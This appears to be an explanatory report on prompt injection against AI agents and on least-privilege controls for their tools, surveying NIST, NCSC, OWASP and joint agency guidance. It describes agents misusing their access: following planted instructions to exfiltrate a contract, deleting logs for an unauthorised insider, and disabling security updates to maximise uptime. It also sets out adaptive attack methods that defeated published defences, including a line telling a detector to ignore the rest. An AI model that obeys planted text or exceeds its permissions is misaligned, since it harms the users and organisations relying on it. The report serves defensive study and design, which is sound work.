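# Prompt injection and least-privilege control of AI agent tools in technical standards

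## What are prompt injection and least privilege, and which documents count as standards?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model (LLM). The attacker puts instructions into text the model will process, and the model follows them as though they came from the person it works for. If the software can only write text, the damage is usually a bad answer. The damage can be much worse with an AI agent, a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions over several steps with limited supervision. An agent acts through tools, which are functions it can call to search a mailbox, query a database, run code or send a message.

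Least privilege is a much older rule of computer security that gives a user or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Because the rule limits what a hostile instruction can achieve after reaching the model, it appears in nearly every technical document about agent security. It does not stop the instruction from reaching the model.

### How an agent works

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describe a system that takes in instructions, gathers further context from other resources, processes the results, possibly acts, and returns a response. They stress that the exchange repeats, so the agent may fetch material for the model many times before anyone sees an answer.

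Suppose an AI office assistant has tools to read the inbox, read company files and send email. An employee asks it to summarise the morning's mail and point out what needs a reply.

1. Ordinary software assembles the context, which is all the text the model will process: the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the employee's request.
2. The model reads the context and produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and the details of the request (the inbox, today's messages). Nothing has happened yet. The call is only a proposal.
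3. The surrounding software executes the call. It contacts the mail server, presents the assistant's credentials and collects the messages.
4. The software adds the messages to the context and runs the model again on the longer text.

The loop repeats until the model answers the employee instead of proposing another tool call, so whatever a tool returns enters the same context as the employee's request. The model never accesses the mail or files directly. Conventional software receives each proposed call before it is executed, and can apply fixed rules and refuse it. Limits on an agent's tools take effect in that software or at the service that receives the call.

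Now suppose that one of the morning's messages comes from an outsider and contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, to find the contract with the firm's largest customer and send it to an address outside the company. The employee cannot see the instruction, but the mail server returns it with the rest of the message. If the model follows it, the model will next propose reading the company files and sending an email with the contract attached. The assistant has tools for both actions, so the software executes them. The employee then receives a summary of the mail.

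### Why a planted instruction looks like a genuine one

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains prompt injection by comparing it with an older attack. SQL is a language in which programs give commands to databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into, say, a website's search box, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database engine can never interpret that text as a command. This works because databases handle commands and data differently.

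A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives one long sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. The developer's rules, the employee's request and the outsider's white text are all part of that sequence. A developer can put labels around the email to mark it as data, but the labels are also tokens in the sequence. They make the model more likely to treat the email as data but don't guarantee it. David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

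The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022. An injection is direct when the attacker types it into the prompt, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to disregard its rules. It is indirect when the attacker plants it in content that the system will read later. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one CV contains hidden instructions to approve the candidate for interview. In joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe an agent that monitors a mailbox and downloads malware after reading instructions in a phishing email. They add that a web search can also bring hostile text into the context.

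*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, uses the same division. It was compiled to give the writers of later standards a common vocabulary. The OECD's summary of the catalogue lists both direct and indirect prompt injection, along with the security of agents. Indirect injection is the greater worry for the office assistant because the attacker needs only the employee's email address, not an account or password.

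### Least privilege

To judge how much harm an injection could do in any system that calls tools, David C suggests assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had those tools directly. Here, the outsider who wrote the white text could read the inbox and the company's files and send mail in the employee's name. A developer who cannot rule out the injection can still reduce the number of things the attacker could do.

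The classic statement of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which says that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It is one of eight principles in the paper, and Levchenko (2017) reproduced the page on which it appears in *Principles*, for a university course on computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the principle was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. They also expected fewer unintended interactions among privileged programs, and fewer programs to audit when someone suspected misuse. The emphasis on accidents suits AI agents well, because an outsider can use prompt injection to cause an agent to make a mistake without breaking into it, even when its user means no harm.

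Three of the other principles on that page bear directly on agents:

- *Fail-safe defaults*: access is refused unless a rule permits it, so that a case the designer forgot ends in refusal.
- *Complete mediation*: the system checks every access to every object, and designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check.
- *Separation of privilege*: some actions need two keys, as a bank's safe-deposit box does. An assistant that cannot send a message until the employee approves it works on this principle.

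Designers still break the second of these. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation connects another supplier's scheduling component to its customer-support agent and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on permissions it checked once and stored, so the attacker reaches account functions that should have needed a fresh check for each request, then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

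Under least privilege, the office assistant needs only one tool to summarise mail, the one that reads the inbox. Without the other two, the white type can still spoil the summary, but the contract stays where it is. The employee will soon want the assistant to do more, however. Answering a customer who has asked for the current price list takes all three tools, the same three the attacker wants. In 1975 a programmer could read a program and list the files it opened, but an agent's necessary actions are hard to predict when it goes into service. Booth and colleagues ask the public how anyone can establish least privilege for such an agent.

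One answer is that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. David C takes this rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, an assistant reading a stranger's email would lose access to the company files and the ability to send, because the stranger has neither. This would prevent the theft of the contract, but it would also stop the assistant from fetching the price list for the customer, at least until a person stepped in.

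Many deployments fail more simply, by giving agents access that no task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

### The confused deputy

The attack on the office assistant resembles an earlier incident that Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in a story he called nearly true. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) in a directory named SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics about its own use in a file there, so the operators gave it permission to write to that directory. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The company's billing records were in SYSX too, and one customer, who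 had learned the name of the billing file, gave that name to the compiler. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The customer had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it wrote there on the customer's behalf. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from both the customer who invoked it and the operators who had installed it, and could not keep the two apart. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority to do what they lack the authority to do themselves. Tymshare first added a command that let the compiler declare whose authority it was using, but the programmers soon found that some applications needed more than two authorities, and the rules grew more complicated. Hardy preferred what he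 called capabilities. The customer would give the compiler an unforgeable reference that both identified a particular file and carried permission to write to it. A customer without permission to write to the billing file would have had no such reference to give.

The office assistant is a deputy of this kind, using the employee's authority to carry out the outsider's instruction. The pattern can also occur without hidden text. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write anywhere in a company's file systems. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to and nothing checks the requester's permissions. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker uses a procurement agent to alter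 contracts and approve payments. The organisation is slow to notice because the audit log records permitted actions by a trusted agent.

### Authentication, authorisation and access tokens

Computer security distinguishes authentication from authorisation. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting access to certain information. For example, checking a traveller's passport is authentication, while granting them a visa is authorisation.

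Both checks succeed in the attack on the office assistant. The mail server correctly confirms that the request comes from the assistant and that the assistant may send mail. Stronger authentication would not help, because neither check covers where the instruction to send the contract came from. It does help against a different attack, in which someone steals an agent's credentials and poses as the agent.

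Agents commonly prove their authority with an access token, a credential that shows a service what a program is authorised to do. Access tokens are unrelated to the tokens of text that a model processes. They descend from the "unforgeable ticket" in Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, which proves its holder's right to an object. Services usually issue them through OAuth, a standard that Booth and colleagues describe as a set of specifications for generating, protecting and delivering such tokens. The employee signs in to the mail service and agrees to let the assistant read her mail. The service's authorisation server then issues a token, which the assistant attaches to each request. She never gives the assistant her password, and she can withdraw the permission later. OAuth is also the main method of authorisation in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which agents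 discover and call external tools and data sources.

A scope is a label in the token that names a permitted kind of access, such as reading mail or sending it. Scopes are the most common way to apply least privilege to an agent. A token with only the scope for reading mail cannot be used to send any, whatever the model outputs. But scopes tend to be coarse. Hardy's capability pointed to one file, whereas a scope for sending mail typically covers every message to every address, including the outsider's.

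### Which documents count as standards

Strictly, a standard is a document that a recognised standards body has adopted through a formal process. People who work on agent security also use the word for many other documents, including government advice and volunteer-maintained lists. The documents differ most in what happens to an organisation that ignores them, so the table lists them from most to least binding.

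| Kind of document | Who writes it | Example | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislatures | The EU's AI Act | A regulator can order changes or impose a fine |
| Certifiable standard | International standards bodies, through expert committees | ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages AI | No certificate, and perhaps no contract with customers who insist on one |
| Control catalogue | Government standards agencies | NIST's SP 800-53 | A US federal agency can fail its security assessment; a private firm usually faces nothing unless a contract names the catalogue |
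| Protocol specification | The developers and companies that maintain the protocol | MCP | Software that departs from the message format may fail to connect |
| Government guidance | National cyber security agencies | The joint guidance on agents | No direct penalty, but hard questions after a breach |
| Community risk list | Volunteers, many from the security industry | OWASP's list for LLM applications | No direct penalty |

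A control is a safeguard that a standard specifies so that an organisation can implement it and an assessor can check it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a community that publishes lists of common software weaknesses. Prompt injection is first on its list for applications that use language models.

Some documents fit the scheme badly. ETSI, a European standards body, has published baseline security requirements for AI as TS 104 223, and David C aligns his advice with them. TS 104 223 is a formal standard, but an organisation can generally ignore it unless a law or contract refers to it. Protocol specifications fit badly for a different reason. Mistakes in the message format soon cause errors, but a program that skips a security recommendation may well connect and run without trouble.

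Drafts carry less weight than their publisher's name suggests. The paper by Booth and colleagues is a request for comments, open from February to April 2026, on a project that NIST was still considering. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated in October 2026, lists the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents only as proposed use cases. An overlay selects controls from a general catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. The page's title reflects an executive order of 29 September 2026 directing US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" for the same technologies. Hindustan Times printed the order in full in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

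A document can also gain force when a more binding one draws on it. NIST describes its guidelines on attacks against AI systems, which contain the catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues, as voluntary. But in its overlay project, NIST intends to draw on that catalogue when it adapts the controls of SP 800-53, which federal agencies must apply to their own systems. If an agency adopts the finished overlays, its assessors could then check for defences against an attack that NIST first described in the voluntary guidelines.

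## Can prompt injection be prevented?

On present evidence, prompt injection cannot be prevented completely. Developers can make an injection much less likely to work, and some made large gains in 2026, but nobody has shown that a language model will resist every wording an attacker could try. The doubt comes partly from how the models work and partly from experiments in which defences that had looked almost perfect collapsed once attackers could study them and try again.

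### An inherently confusable deputy

In December 2025, David C compared SQL injection with prompt injection to warn security professionals, many of whom mistook prompt injection for a familiar kind of flaw. In cross-site scripting, text that an attacker submits to a website runs as code in other visitors' browsers. In a buffer overflow, input too long for its place in memory can end up running as part of the program. Both flaws let data act as instructions, and engineers counter them by enforcing a separation between data and instructions. The same fix may never be available for a language model, because the model has no such separation to enforce.

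David C prefers to class prompt injection as a confused deputy problem. Tymshare could have repaired its compiler by replacing a broad permission with references to particular files, but no such repair exists for a language model, so he calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He concludes that organisations have to manage prompt injection as a continuing risk. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for it.

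David C recommends that developers and the managers who own the risk learn that prompt injection exists and that no product removes it. He advises designers to concentrate on safeguards outside the model, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. They can also use techniques that make injection harder, though he warns buyers about any vendor who claims to stop it. They should also log enough to notice an attack. An attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right, so failed tool calls may reveal an attempt early.

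David C's argument shows that a model with no boundary between instructions and data offers no guarantee against prompt injection. Only testing can establish how often injections succeed, because such a model might follow one planted instruction in two or one in a million.

### NIST's definitions and its caution

NIST's attack catalogue (Vassilev et al., 2025) classifies prompt injections as direct or indirect by attacker. The attacker is the system's main user in a direct injection and a third party in an indirect one, where the main user is often the victim.

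NIST sorts the harm from indirect injection into three kinds. An attack on availability might tell the model not to use its search tool. An attack on integrity might make it leave certain sources out of a summary, or carry out the attacker's task alongside the user's. An attack on privacy might forward the user's mail. NIST also describes a worm, an email that tells the model reading it to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contacts.

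NIST and David C agree that prompt injection works because the models combine the channel for data with the channel for instructions. NIST claims less than David C about the future. Its statement that mitigations "do not offer full protection" concerns those available in March 2025. The same document mentions theoretical results implying that fully robust systems may be impossible without extra assumptions, but these results concern machine learning in general. NIST also warns that new defences often appear very powerful in tests until someone tries an attack their designers did not foresee, and says that researchers who propose a defence should therefore also try to break it.

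### The hijacking tests of January 2025

Two months earlier, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had shown how much the choice of attack matters. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on an agent that used the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a public framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each test, the agent receives a legitimate task and, while doing it, encounters data containing an instruction to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

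The strongest attack already in the framework succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then wrote new attacks specifically for this model, using some of the workspace tasks to develop them and holding back others to test them. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the held-back tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they weren't designed for. The agent was the same throughout, so a buyer who had seen only the 11% figure would have greatly underestimated how vulnerable it was.

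CAISI also measured the effect of repeated attacks. A model's output varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger, through running a malicious script, to stealing and deleting the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The script attack often succeeded. The file theft rarely did, but CAISI cautions against ignoring it because a single success would do so much damage.

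### Three defences and how they fail

Most attempts to make models resist injection mark untrusted text as data, train the model to rank some instructions above others, or add a detector that looks for attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences that together cover all three approaches. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two of the defences mainly address jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden material out of a model, and the other ten deal wholly or partly with prompt injection.

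The team objected that designers usually test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks. Their own attacks were adaptive, meaning that the attacker adjusts to the defence. A program proposes candidate texts, scores each by how the system responds, keeps the most promising and produces variations on them. In one version a language model suggests the variations, and in another the attacking model is trained using the scores. The team also ran a competition in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

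Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model which text to attend to. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps track of it. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a success rate as low as 1% against these defences, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful injection presented inviting an outsider to the company's Slack as a routine validation step that company policy required before the user's request could go ahead. Repeating the request does not help here, because the model is still trying to fulfil it. David C notes that marking does make injection harder, and the 1% figure supports this for attackers who use only existing attacks.

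Developers can train a model to rank instructions by showing it many injections and rewarding it for following the trusted instruction. Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but Nasr and colleagues raised it to 96%. They also attacked StruQ, a similar defence, and made the model print a chosen word in place of its answer in every case they tried. Many of the successful injections imitated the developer's own instructions, which the model had learned to prioritise but still had to identify by their wording.

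*Detecting attacks.* A detector is usually a second, smaller model that reads incoming text and blocks anything it classifies as an attack. The adaptive search got past three of them (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) more than 90% of the time, and past a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The texts that got through often looked like routine office instructions. In one, a new policy required logging every calendar change by deleting a certain file. Out of context, nothing marks that instruction as hostile, and a detector strict enough to block it would also block a lot of legitimate mail. Simple lists of forbidden phrases do worse because, as David C points out, an attacker can rephrase the same request in endless ways.

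MELON, a cleverer kind of detector, relies on attackers not knowing its design. It runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent proposes the same tool call both times, the call must have come from the tool's output rather than the user. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without being told how it worked. An attacker who knew the full design raised the rate to 95% by adding a line that told any system doing a summary to ignore the rest.

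These figures show that a determined attacker can break the defences, but not what resources the attacker would need, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed large amounts of computing and, for the detectors, gave the search program the detector's confidence score after each try. Few criminals would have that information. But the human competitors had much less information too, and at least one of them succeeded in every scenario in a subset where the program succeeded 69% of the time. The team still thinks detectors are worth having because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

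### Results for newer models

All those tests used models that developers have since replaced. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a later public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, most of them from 2025. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply did not reveal the attack. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and text planted in a marketing message makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

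Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that attackers found at least one way into every model. Even against Claude Opus 4.5, they succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. Attackers had some advantages over an outsider sending an email, because they could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action the agent had to take for the attack to succeed. However, the rates also count every draft that a competitor tried and discarded, which lowers them.

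The lowest published failure rates for models released in 2026 come from OpenAI's own tests, which use GPT-Red, an automated attacker the company built. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI added results for its GPT-5.6 models on 3 August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest failure rate, at 3.77% of indirect attacks, but failed on about 0.05% of direct ones. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the newer model failed on 0.21% of indirect attacks. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models pass them almost every time.

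Tests from outside the large developers give much higher rates. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a May 2026 leaderboard for the LivePI indirect injection benchmark, lists rates between about 11% and 30% for five models. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, combines results from several generations of models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.4. Attacks compromised the agent 19.6% of the time according to a language model acting as judge, and 15.4% according to a simpler rule-based check. No model openly refused in more than 1% of runs, so when an attack failed, the agent usually carried on and the user would have had no warning of the attempt.

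| Test | Model | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-Red | GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-Red | GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-Red | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| LivePI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | Wizwand |
| LivePI | Kimi K2.5 | 16.6% | Wizwand |
| LivePI | GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% | Wizwand |
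| LivePI | GLM-5 | 27.8% | Wizwand |
| LivePI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | Wizwand |
| INFUSE | Average over several generations | 19.6% or 15.4%, depending on the judge | *INFUSE* |

Rates from different tests are not directly comparable. The first two tests use different attacks and have no models in common, so the table cannot show how GPT-6 Astra would do on LivePI or how Claude Opus 4.6 would do against GPT-Red. Comparisons within one test are more informative.

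### What repetition does to a low rate

Even if each malicious email has only a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends many is likely to succeed at least once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.21%, the probability would be about 19% for a hundred attempts and 88% for a thousand.

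Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that when Gray Swan tested the model with a set of very strong attacks, 4.7% succeeded on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula for independent attempts would predict 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. One likely explanation is that some targets are much harder than others. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every attempt has a 1% chance against any target, or that attacks always succeed against one target in a hundred and never against the other 99, in which case repetition gains the attacker nothing. Whenever the chances vary between targets, applying the formula to the average overstates the effect of repetition.

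That offers some reassurance against an attacker who sends the same text repeatedly, but less against one who rewrites it after each failure. In the Gray Swan competition, the number of successes against each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so competitors kept finding attacks that worked. Dziemian and colleagues also reran attacks that had beaten Claude and GPT models, and at least half succeeded again on the same model.

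Anyone with an account on the same model can build a copy of the office assistant, try hundreds of wordings of the attack on it, and send the victim only the one that works. The victim's logs would then show none of the failed tool calls that David C hopes to catch, and the single email's chance of success would be closer to 50% than to 0.5%. This works only if the copy resembles the real assistant, which is harder to achieve when the attacker knows little about it.

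The amount of outside material an agent reads affects its risk even when attackers do not adapt. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents in working software environments, identifies persistence and scale as the main danger of indirect injection, since moderate success rates add up as agents read more. In its tests, hiding an instruction inside ordinary task-related text made it harder to spot but often less effective.

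### The case for better models, and why standards still plan for failure

Better training has greatly reduced the risk. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's figure for the success rate of indirect attacks fell about eighteenfold. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need some 330 for an even chance against Astra, compared with 18 against Sol, and many attackers would give up or get caught first. Google's models improved too. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks that had each beaten at least one model, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. They found no significant link between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance to injection, and how a model was trained seemed to matter more. If so, developers can improve resistance by working on it directly.

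Training methods have also improved. Nasr and colleagues criticised training on a fixed set of old attacks. In their view, the only training that has produced meaningful robustness is the kind in which an attacker keeps searching for new attacks while the model learns. OpenAI's work with GPT-Red takes this approach. An optimist could add that some remaining risk is acceptable, since companies let employees use email even though people fall for fraudulent messages.

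But Nasr and colleagues say this robustness extends only to the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI both trains and tests its models against GPT-Red, so the 99.79% figure is good evidence that they resist GPT-Red but weaker evidence that they would resist a patient person with a new idea. The 11% and 81% figures from January 2025 came from this kind of gap. More failed attacks cannot close it, because an attack nobody has tried may still succeed.

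The comparison with people also has limits, because a fraudulent email that fools one employee may not fool a colleague, whereas a wording that works against a popular model can work in every company that uses that model. In the Gray Swan competition, one family of nearly identical texts, which told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

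Writers of standards also cannot know which model an organisation will use. The rate in the tests above ranged from a fraction of 1% to almost 30%, and a supplier can replace one model with another overnight. A low rate may be acceptable for an assistant that drafts replies but not for one that makes payments. NIST therefore suggests that developers assume injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted material. They might divide the work among several models with different permissions, or let the model reach untrusted sources only through narrow, well-defined interfaces.

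People who build the models have come to a similar view. Dziemian's co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all of which had models in the competition, and they call for defences in the system around the model as well as better training. Such defences have faults, but clever wording cannot get past the simplest of them. If the office assistant's token lacks the scope for sending mail, the mail server will refuse to send the contract however many times it is asked.

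## What do the OWASP lists and government guidance recommend?

OWASP and the national cyber security agencies both advise organisations to assume that an injection will sometimes succeed, and to limit in advance what the agent could then do. Both recommend giving the agent few tools, keeping each tool's permissions narrow, and having a person approve the actions that could do most damage. The agencies go further than OWASP on identity, logging and management, and they advise against using agents for sensitive work.

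### Prompt injection and excessive agency

OWASP publishes two lists relevant to agents. The older, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, ranks the risks in software built around a language model. Its third edition, published in August 2026, again ranks prompt injection first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's main advice to designers is to assume that planted text will eventually get past the model's defences, and to use controls outside the model to restrict what it may do and what its outputs may reach. David C of the NCSC gives the same advice.

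Excessive Agency is third on the list. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that lets an application take damaging actions when the model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever the cause. Either a planted instruction or a clumsy request from an honest user can trigger it. By this definition, the office assistant has the vulnerability even before an attacker writes to it.

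OWASP gives three root causes, and the assistant could suffer from all of them:

- *Excessive functionality* means tools or functions that the task does not require. An assistant that only summarises mail has no use for a tool that sends it.
- *Excessive permissions* means a useful tool with too much access. In OWASP's example, a tool for reading one user's documents connects through a privileged account that can open everybody's.
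- *Excessive autonomy* means that the application takes high-impact actions without checking with anyone. OWASP's example is a tool that deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

Each cause needs its own fix. If the company replaces the privileged account with the employee's own, the assistant can still send an outsider any file she can open. If the company instead keeps the privileged account and adds a confirmation step for outgoing mail, the assistant can still put a colleague's salary into her morning summary.

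Excessive Agency ranked sixth in 2025, as its code, LLM06, shows. OWASP's announcement of the new edition confirms the rise to third, but only in a statement by a supporter, Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity (OWASP, 2026). According to the announcement, practitioners ranked the risks, as before, and OWASP then tested their judgement against thousands of recorded incidents. OWASP does not explain there how much weight the incidents carried.

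The votes must have strongly affected the ranking, because prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low incident count to security teams working hard to stop injection, so that few clean examples reach a public database. That is plausible, and victims may also fail to recognise an injection when their logs contain only permitted actions. But the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried injection, and OWASP's explanation doesn't rule that out. According to Bargury, expert opinion and incident records match most clearly on Excessive Agency. If he is right, the evidence for restricting agents' tools is stronger than the evidence for ranking prompt injection first.

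### Least agency

The OWASP list for LLM applications treats the model as one component of a program. In December 2025, OWASP published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers models that call tools, keep memories between sessions and trigger actions in other systems. Three of its entries describe different aspects of the attack on the office assistant.

In *agent goal hijack* (ASI01), an attacker changes what the agent is trying to achieve. The white text does this by replacing "summarise the mail" with "find the contract and send it". Prompt injection is the obvious method, but a forged message from another agent could have the same effect.

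In *tool misuse* (ASI02), the agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way. For example, the assistant's mail tool has no bug and the assistant is allowed to send mail, but the message it sends contains the contract.

*Identity and privilege abuse* (ASI03) covers authority that an agent inherits, stores or borrows and then uses for the wrong party. It includes Hardy's confused deputy and the case of an outsider who has no account at the company but benefits from an employee's access.

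One email can cause all three, but the entries call for different safeguards. Separating trusted and untrusted text better makes the hijack less likely. A mail tool that accepts only known addresses prevents the misuse even if the hijack succeeds. A credential without access to the contract prevents the theft even if both other safeguards fail.

The agentic list also introduces least agency, a broader rule than least privilege, under which an agent should have only the autonomy its task needs. For example, two assistants might have identical tokens for sending mail, but one sends its replies immediately while the other leaves them as drafts for the employee. Their privileges are equal, but the second has less agency, so an attacker can do less with it through prompt injection.

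Following the rule strictly sometimes means not using an agent. A short script could fetch the morning's messages, pass them to a model one at a time, and ask for a two-line summary of each. The model would never choose a tool, and instructions hidden in white text could corrupt only the summary of the message that contained them. The script would be less flexible, though, because it could not look up an earlier email to make sense of a new one.

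The lists advise developers but cannot stop a running agent. OWASP is trying to fill that gap with the Agent Control Standard, and announced in September 2026 that the standard had been donated to the project. It expects the standard to extend its guidance towards "practical runtime enforcement" (controls that act while the agent is working). The standard's description in OWASP's *Resources Library* calls for agents to be inspectable, traceable and instrumentable, meaning that people should be able to examine what an agent consists of, reconstruct what it did, and attach software that monitors it.

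Enforcement depends on such access, because a policy engine can only block tool calls that it can detect. But the three properties do not determine which calls it should block. If a company made the office assistant fully inspectable, traceable and instrumentable but left its permissions unchanged, the assistant could still send the contract outside the company, and the company would only have a record of it. Despite its name, the Agent Control Standard is a community document like the two lists, and has no more formal force than they do.

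### What the six agencies advise

Government advice gives more operational detail. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, dated 1 May 2026, is joint guidance from six agencies in five countries, including two from the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The guidance is for developers and vendors as well as organisations that run agents, and it sorts the risks into five classes.

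| Class of risk | What can go wrong | An example from the agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job requires, or someone steals its identity | An email assistant can write to any inbox |
| Design and configuration | Developers build in a weakness before the agent goes into service | The system checks permissions only at start-up |
| Behaviour | The agent acts in a way nobody intended | An agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots |
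| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | An agent picks a malicious tool, which feeds it harmful instructions |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Several agents share a payment decision and leave fragmented logs |

The agencies treat prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from language models and as one way to cause harmful behaviour, but do not give it a class of its own. This fits their view that AI security is part of ordinary cyber security and that organisations should manage it within their existing frameworks.

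Privilege is the first of the five, and its main scenario involves a procurement agent. The organisation gives the agent broad access to finance, email and contracts to reduce friction, and evaluates its permissions only at deployment. An attacker who compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow inherits the agent's privileges without having to break into the finance system. Other agents have also come to trust the procurement agent's output. A harmless-looking tool can therefore be as dangerous as the most powerful permission of the agent that uses it, and a company that reviews each tool in isolation would miss this.

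The agencies recommend that operators draw up an allow list of approved tools and versions before an agent goes into service, and verify the list regularly. Every agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and the organisation should deny access to any agent or key missing from a central registry. While the agent runs, a central policy decision point (a service that decides whether to allow access) should check its identity and authorisation at every request. High-impact actions should require credentials issued for that action, and agents should not be allowed to alter their own privileges.

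They also recommend that a person approve actions where an error would be costly, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting important records. System designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because if the agent could decide, an attacker would only need to convince it that sending the contract was routine.

The agencies also recommend dividing the work between roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In the office assistant, one component would read the outsider's email but be unable to send any, and another would send mail without reading the inbox. The division fails if the reader passes on the white text, so the agencies want strict controls on what passes between agents. For instance, a reader that could pass on only a message number and a category would leave little room for an instruction.

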